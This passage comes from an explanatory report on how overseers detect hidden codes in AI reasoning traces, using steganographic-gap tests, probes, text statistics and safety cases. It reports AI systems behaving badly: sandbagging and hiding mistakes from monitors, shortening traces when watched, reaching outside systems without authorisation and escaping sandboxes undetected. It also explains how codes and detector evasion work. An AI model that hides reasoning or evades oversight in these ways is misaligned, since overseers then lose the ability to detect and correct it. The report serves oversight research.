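The loan result also means that the gap won't catch most reworded reasoning. If an agent describes destroying evidence as tidying up older files, a trusted model can predict from that description that the files will disappear. The reasoning improves both models' predictions equally, so the gap is zero. The trusted model's prediction may still be useful to the overseer, who could compare it with what a harmless plan would involve.

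The codes that produced large gaps were all easy to see. Rot13 and the letter-pair cipher turn text into gibberish, and "Sun" and "Moon" are rare words in a trace about coins. A perplexity check or a word count would probably have found all three. These experiments support the claim that the gap measures how unreadable a code is to the trusted model, but they don't show that the measure works on innocuous-looking text, where it would have the greatest advantage over statistics.

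### Helping the trusted model read the trace

A large gap means that the trusted model is missing something, and the overseer can then try to help it find out what. Anwar and colleagues first made the trusted model reason for longer about traces containing the code words "Sun" and "Moon", by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. As it reasoned for longer, the gap shrank, and it more often stated what the code words meant.

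They also trained a small model to paraphrase the traces that contained four code words. An ordinary paraphraser can close the gap by destroying the hidden content, which makes the trace useless to both models. They therefore rewarded this paraphraser for reducing the gap but penalised it whenever the suspect model's answer changed, so the easiest remaining way to earn the reward was to make the code readable. The trained paraphraser almost eliminated the gap by raising the trusted model's gain, while the suspect model's gain stayed about the same. A second paraphraser, trained without the reward for closing the gap, didn't achieve this.

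A monitor could read such a paraphraser's output instead of the original trace. Training one requires repeated access to the suspect model and many traces that use the code, and a four-word code is much easier to learn than one that might develop in a large model.

### Where the gap can mislead

The definition compares the best scores each model could achieve, but an overseer can only estimate these by prompting the models. The overseer may therefore see a code where there is none if the trusted model does worse than it could, or miss a real one if the suspect model does.

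The trusted model's ability matters just as much. If it scores 20% without the traces and 70% with them, while the suspect model goes from 40% to 90%, both gain 50 points and the gap is zero, although the trusted model may have missed part of the content. A weak trusted model can also cause a false alarm if the reasoning is readable but too difficult for it. Anwar and colleagues suggest testing several trusted models of different abilities, since a gap that remains with very capable ones is better evidence of a code. A developer checking the world's most capable model may not have an equally capable trusted model.

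The result also depends on which question the overseer asks. Anwar and colleagues inserted sentences such as "I am in evaluation mode" into some traces on mathematics and other subjects, then encoded the traces with Rot13, which changes letters but not digits. The gap stayed near zero when the task was to answer the original problem, because the numbers were still readable, but rose sharply when the task was to tell whether the trace mentioned being evaluated. They recommend using a set of questions based on specific threats. They also propose future versions of the test that need no chosen question, for example by measuring how well each model can fill in missing parts of a trace.

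A suspect model could also answer badly on purpose to hide its gain. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is harder than it sounds, because a model that gets no help from its own reasoning would look suspicious. To avoid suspicion, the suspect model would have to gain about as much as the trusted model, whose identity the overseer can keep secret. This argument is weaker for recent models, since GPT-6 Astra could hide most of its deliberate mistakes from a monitor in OpenAI's tests. But Astra only had to get some answers wrong, without having to match another model's unknown score.

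The test can also miss a message whose effect comes later. If a trace contains an instruction for an agent to copy some files next month, a test that ends today may show no difference in behaviour.

Rare codes are difficult to detect because they barely change the average gap. If each of the four accuracies is close to 50% and comes from $n$ independent questions, the standard error of the gap is about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 questions, that is 10 percentage points, so a gap of 40 points is easy to detect. If the model uses its code in only one trace in 100, the average gap falls to 0.4 points, and the overseer would need about 250,000 questions for it to reach two standard errors. Testing suspicious traces separately would help, but another method has to identify them first.

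### Corrupting one value

The steganographic gap measures whether a trace helps a model, but not which part of the trace the model uses. Schulz and colleagues tested that more directly by changing one hidden value and letting the model continue.

In the soup recipe from the first section, a sentence that starts with a vowel means the switch is on. The original second sentence, "Add a little salt," means on, and an overseer changes it to "Sprinkle in a little salt," which means off. The next instruction is to flip the switch. If the model reads the value from the text, it flips the switch from off to on, so the third sentence should start with a vowel. If the model has tracked the switch silently, it flips the switch from on to off, so the third sentence should still start with a consonant.

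Two of Schulz and colleagues' successful models, Nemotron-3-Super and gpt-oss-120B, wrote values that fitted neither the true sequence nor the altered one, instead of carrying the false value forward. This suggests that the change disrupted them, but it isn't clear what they had been relying on.

Schulz and colleagues call the evidence good but not conclusive, because a model rarely sees an error like this in normal use. The test shows only which source the model follows when its text and its silent calculation disagree. When they agree, the model may use both. To replace one valid value with another, the overseer must also know the code, so the test is better for studying a known code than for finding an unknown one.

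### Testing for the ability

In *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (December 2026), Shiromani aims to find out whether a model can reason steganographically at all. Transfer learning is the effect that training on one task has on a model's performance or progress on another.

The ability to reason steganographically matters for Schulz's safety argument. If a model lacks it, an overseer can rule out this kind of hidden reasoning in all of the model's traces without checking each one. An overseer who finds that a model has the ability still doesn't know whether the model ever uses it.

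A test of steganographic reasoning also has to distinguish it from hiding values the model is given and from reasoning in an obvious code, both of which models learn much more easily. Evidence of either skill is therefore weak evidence that a model can reason steganographically.

### Looking inside the model

Text statistics and the steganographic gap use only the model's inputs and outputs. A developer with access to the weights can also record the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute as it processes and generates text. A probe is a small program trained to predict a piece of information from these numbers.

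Westphal and colleagues used probes against a threat other than hidden reasoning, in which a company runs an open model on its own computers without knowing that an attacker has trained it to leak secrets. When a prompt contains a secret, the model hides it in ordinary-looking text, and the attacker decodes the secret once the company publishes the text. The steganographic gap is hard to apply to this threat because the intended reader is outside the company.

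The researchers used probes to try to recover four-letter secrets from the models' activations. Even an unaltered model may keep some record of a secret in its prompt, so they compared each altered model with its original version. The probes were up to 33% more accurate on the altered models, with the clearest signal in the later layers. The signal also appeared in a control version whose output no one could decode, so detecting it doesn't require decoding the output.

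In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on five open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model to hide a four-character secret in 32 tokens of text, one bit per token. The models got all 32 bits right in 38% to 62% of attempts. The researchers used two types of probe, one based on a linear formula and the other on a small neural network. Each type detected four of the five altered models, and together they detected all five.

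Westphal and colleagues set the threshold for each type of probe to give a false-positive rate of 5%, by fitting the probes repeatedly to the unaltered model. An overseer who acts on an alarm from either type could therefore have a false-positive rate of up to 10%. The rate might be higher for models with harmless additional training, because that training also changes activations. They also found that attackers can train a model to evade both types of probe, but carefully designed test prompts can make the secret detectable again.

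These results don't carry over directly to reasoning traces. The researchers chose the secrets, so they knew what to probe for, but someone overseeing a reasoning model usually doesn't know which intermediate results the model might hide. Even if a probe found a running total in the activations, that alone would be weak evidence of a code, because a model also has to represent the total when it calculates it openly or without writing it down.

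### What each test requires

The tests need different kinds of access, and a positive result has a different meaning for each.

| Test | What the overseer needs | What a positive result indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Text statistics | The text and a reference for normal text, and for some tests the token probabilities | The text differs from the reference |
| Steganographic gap | A way to show saved traces to the suspect model, a comparable trusted model, and questions with known answers | The suspect gets more help from the traces than the trusted model does |
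| Corruption test | Knowledge of the code, and a way to edit a trace and let the model continue | The model uses the value in the text |
| Transfer-based test | A way to train the model | The model has the ability to reason steganographically |
| Activation probes | The model's activations, known secrets and an unaltered version of the model | The secret is unusually easy to read inside the model |

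A developer can usually replay a trace by running the model in a sandbox where its actions do no harm. An outside evaluator can do this only if the company provides the full traces and lets the evaluator feed them back to the model. Transfer-based tests and probes require much deeper access, which companies rarely give outsiders for their best models.

Text statistics require the least access. An investigator can apply them to stored traces years later, even if the company has deleted the model that wrote them. They also take little enough computation to run on every trace, whereas measuring the steganographic gap takes at least four answers per question. Measuring the gap requires no sample of normal text, but the overseer must supply a trusted model and a question instead.

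## Where text statistics fit in oversight of AI systems

Text statistics take little computing power, so a developer could run them on every trace. An overseer could use the results to block a trace, choose traces for review, notice that a model's style has changed between training checkpoints, or argue that a model's traces contain no hidden content. A detector that is good enough for one use can be useless for another, because different errors matter in each.

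### Blocking a trace while the model writes it

A blocking detector has to judge an unfinished text quickly enough to stop the model before it acts. False alarms add up because an agent's work consists of many steps. Suppose a detector checks the trace at each of 200 steps and has a false-positive rate of 1% per step. If its errors are independent, it will interrupt 87% of harmless tasks at least once. To interrupt only 2% of them, it would need a rate of 0.01% per step, and showing that a detector was that reliable would take about 30,000 harmless steps without a false alarm. A step may also contain only a few dozen word choices, too few to reveal a carefully designed code.

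Some carriers are simple enough to handle automatically. Invisible characters and letters that imitate other letters have almost no legitimate use in an English trace, so software can delete or replace them before the next step without stopping the model. This destroys any content they carried and does little harm if there was none.

Even a clear alarm doesn't always stop an agent quickly. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report on an agent that used DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach an external chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but the run went on for another two and a half hours. A statistical alarm about word choice would be much harder to interpret, so staff would probably take longer to act on it.

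### Choosing traces for human review

A detector that selects traces for review can be useful even if most of its flags are wrong, as long as hidden messages are more common among the flagged traces than in a random sample. In the earlier example of a million traces, only about one flag in 200 was correct, but a random sample would contain one hidden message per 10,000 traces on average.

The detector would also have to report which feature triggered the alarm, because a reviewer can see the problem in a trace containing "Let's hack" but would see nothing wrong with a soup recipe whose first letters are unusual. The reviewers would then need other tests, such as pooling more traces from the same agent or checking whether the trace helps the model that wrote it more than it helps a trusted model.

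Anthropic ran a two-stage search in 2026, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

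The first scan resembled a simple text statistic, and it worked because Anthropic knew which signs to look for. An agent that contacts a website usually leaves an address in the log, but nobody knows in advance what mark an invented code would leave. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents because it left out a set that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set only while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A detector's measured miss rate doesn't include incidents in transcripts that were never searched.

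### Comparing training checkpoints

Text statistics are best suited to showing that a model's style has shifted during training. The overseer can pool as many traces as two checkpoints can generate, and doesn't have to judge any single trace. Suppose training raises a model's use of "start" from 20% to 21%. With 80,000 independent choices from each checkpoint, the difference would be five standard deviations, which chance would rarely produce even among 10,000 features. A threshold of two standard deviations would flag about 450 of those features by chance alone.

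The developer needs to save the checkpoints and run them with the same prompts and sampling settings. Someone also has to read examples of whatever changed, since the shift may be harmless. A detected shift is mainly a reason to run slower tests on the two checkpoints, such as paraphrasing their traces or measuring the steganographic gap.

Trace length should be one of the features. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the GPT-6 Astra system card, reports that Astra shortens its trace disproportionately when it has information that it is being monitored and is doing something bad. A developer could look for this by comparing traces from harmful and harmless tasks, each run with and without a mention of monitoring. If the mention cut the average trace from 1,000 tokens to 900 on harmless tasks and from 1,000 to 400 on harmful ones, the model would clearly be treating the two kinds of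 task differently.

OpenAI already publishes a related early-warning measure, a test of how well models can follow instructions about their traces. It calls the test a "canary" and promised to report the scores in system cards from GPT-5.4 Thinking onwards. Comparing checkpoints would instead measure what a model does to its trace without being told.

### Evidence that nothing is hidden

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. To argue in a safety case that traces contain no hidden content because a detector raised no alarm, a developer has to show that the detector would probably have raised one if they did. This requires an upper limit on the detector's miss rate. Cachin's bound can't provide one because it gives only the lowest miss rate that any detector could achieve.

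Suppose evaluators start with a 10% probability that a model uses a code, and think the detector can recognise only half of the codes the model might use. Even if the detector always recognises those codes and flags none of a billion traces, the probability that the model uses a code falls only to 5.3%. Checking more traces wouldn't lower it further, because the detector would also flag nothing if the model used one of the other codes.

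Developers can measure a detector's miss rate by planting coded messages. If the detector catches all of 300 planted messages, they can be 95% confident that it misses at most about 1% of messages of that kind. But a code that a model develops during training may differ from the planted ones, so the miss rate could be much higher. Developers would need separate arguments to address plans that the model rewords or never writes down.

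Text statistics can support narrow claims, such as that a model's traces contain no invisible characters or that non-Latin scripts have not become more common during training. A developer has a better chance of supporting the broader claim that the traces contain no hidden reasoning by showing that the model cannot hide complex reasoning.

### What developers and evaluators do

Anthropic's safety argument relies on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the first of eight claims about misalignment in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, summarises the evidence: the models do poorly on tests of opaque reasoning, leaving things out of traces, disguising actions and acting selectively. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false, and lists as a limitation that its models'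 covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but questions the evidence, because a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the tests and do badly on purpose.

Anthropic's published evaluation for encoded reasoning, the distillation test, compares models' accuracy and doesn't use text statistics. As evidence for a safety case, a negative result has the same weakness as one from a statistical detector, because the test would miss a code that survived its paraphrasing.

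METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After they saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, its monitoring also seemed weaker to them than the public evidence suggested.

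Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't analyse any traces themselves, with text statistics or otherwise. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's checks.

OpenAI relies more openly on reading traces. It calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, and notes that monitors could also use actions or the model's activations. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, argues that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because models' new abilities make it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation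 or nuclear power.

OpenAI monitors Astra in production with a language model that reads Astra's inputs, reasoning trace, actions and outputs. In system card passages quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI describes this monitoring as an additional layer of protection and Astra's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. It also warns that if later models become harder to monitor at the same rate, it would soon be much less confident of detecting many kinds of misaligned behaviour. The company is investigating activation monitoring and training methods that might encourage readable traces without encouraging concealment. The system card's canary test checks simple properties of the text, but only to see whether the model followed an instruction.

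The UK AI Security Institute took a wider view in May with *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities. They identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse, and concluded that it probably will unless developers intervene. They regard reasoning traces as the most informative signal for monitoring at present. Monitoring actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight but isn't sufficient, and methods that look inside the model aren't yet mature enough to replace traces.

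Taylor and colleagues make three recommendations to developers:

- Track and report changes in the properties that oversight depends on.
- Design systems to preserve the means of overseeing them.
- Invest in newer oversight methods as fallbacks.

These recommendations don't depend on text statistics, but comparing checkpoints could help with the first by showing that traces were drifting away from ordinary language before people found them hard to read. Such a comparison couldn't measure some other important properties, such as opaque serial depth, which is roughly how many steps of reasoning an architecture allows before the model has to write something down. Redwood Research proposes independently verified reports on opaque serial depth for internal prototypes as well as released models. Evaluators would have to learn it from the architecture or from employees, since the text of a trace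 doesn't contain it.

### How much assurance traces can give

Researchers broadly agree that monitors catch more misbehaviour when they read traces, but disagree about how much a developer can conclude when a monitor finds nothing.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons to rely on traces. Difficult tasks force a transformer to write its reasoning down, and models struggle to suppress information even when told to. Recent incidents offer some support. Rein finds that the incidents left a lot of evidence in traces and logs, and concludes that current AI systems are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers.

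METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a more direct test. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and managed to disable or fool the company's monitors with modest effort. But monitors with access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming as well would have caught the attack almost immediately. METR therefore expects it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

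The opposing case is that both of Korbak's reasons are getting weaker. Astra follows most instructions about what to leave out of its trace, and without writing anything, it can solve much harder problems than earlier models could. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain of thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing". The paper argues that if growing capability is the only cause of this decline, trace monitoring is unlikely to survive another year without active improvement.

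The commentary also disputes OpenAI's suggestion that the risk may be largely limited to harmful tasks that need no written reasoning. OpenAI bases this on its own tests, in which Astra couldn't hide the reasoning for a difficult calculation. The commentary argues that a model could decide on a harmful goal silently and use its trace only for steps that look innocent, in which case text statistics would not help.

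The incidents are also a biased sample. People discover misbehaviour more easily when it leaves readable evidence, so the known cases would mostly contain such evidence even if many others didn't. METR's test in Anthropic's offices avoids this bias, but it assumes a model would have to write down the kind of notes a person needs.

Monitoring actions is the obvious fallback, but it also seems to be getting harder. 凤凰网 reports that the newest model in AISI's sandbox tests, which AISI calls Derwent without naming its developer, escaped without triggering an alarm in 32% of the attempts it carried out. That share is lower than Claude Mythos 5.2's but more than twice that of earlier models. AISI considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

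*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) treats this as a question of accountability and argues that AI companies shouldn't make their models more capable if that makes them harder for people to scrutinise. The evidence supports continuing to monitor traces, which has caught real misbehaviour. It gives much weaker support to a safety case that treats a clean trace as proof that a model is harmless, and adding a statistical detector would do little to strengthen that case.

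### Keeping a detector out of training

If a developer penalises a model for setting off a working detector, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer hiding content or by moving the content to a carrier that the detector doesn't measure. The alarms stop in both cases, so the developer can no longer use the detector to find out which happened. The model may lose very little capacity for hidden content by evading the detector, just as the writer in the synonym example lost little by restoring the normal word frequencies. Baker and colleagues saw a similar problem when they penalised visible intentions to cheat and the cheating continued.

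A detector can influence training without an explicit penalty. If a developer discards flagged traces and trains on the rest, the model learns from any hidden content the detector missed. Choosing whichever of several finished models the detector flags least has a similar but much weaker effect. Picking one of eight models applies at most three bits of selection, whereas a reward for every trace can push the model in the same direction many thousands of times.

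OpenAI has committed not to optimise its frontier models' reasoning traces directly. Anthropic's risk report includes a section on how its training exposed traces to grading pressure, and thezvi's heading for that section adds "quite a lot". *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests this exposure as a possible reason why earlier Claude models had more control over their traces than OpenAI's models did, but offers no direct evidence.

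Some developers might decide to train on traces anyway. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that rewarding good reasoning steps has been proposed as a way to make models safer. Future research may show that this is worthwhile even if it makes traces less useful to monitors. A developer who did so could no longer treat a detector's failure to flag anything as independent evidence that the traces hide nothing.

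To keep a detector separate, the developer would have to exclude its scores from rewards, from the selection of training data and from routine decisions about which model to keep. The developer would also have to protect the code, thresholds and planted examples from the models, since AI agents now write much of the software that trains their successors. Rein recommends treating traces as untrusted input and the systems that record and display them as security-critical. The same reasoning applies to a program that analyses traces.

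The developer still has to act on the detector's alarms. A sensible response is to look for the cause, such as a reward that favours unreadable text, correct it, and check the new model with a second detector that measures different features. Making small changes and retraining until the first detector stops raising alarms would select for models that evade it. An outside evaluator could hold the second detector and tell the developer only whether a model passed. Each answer would still give the developer up to one bit of information about how to pass, so the evaluator would have to limit the number of attempts.
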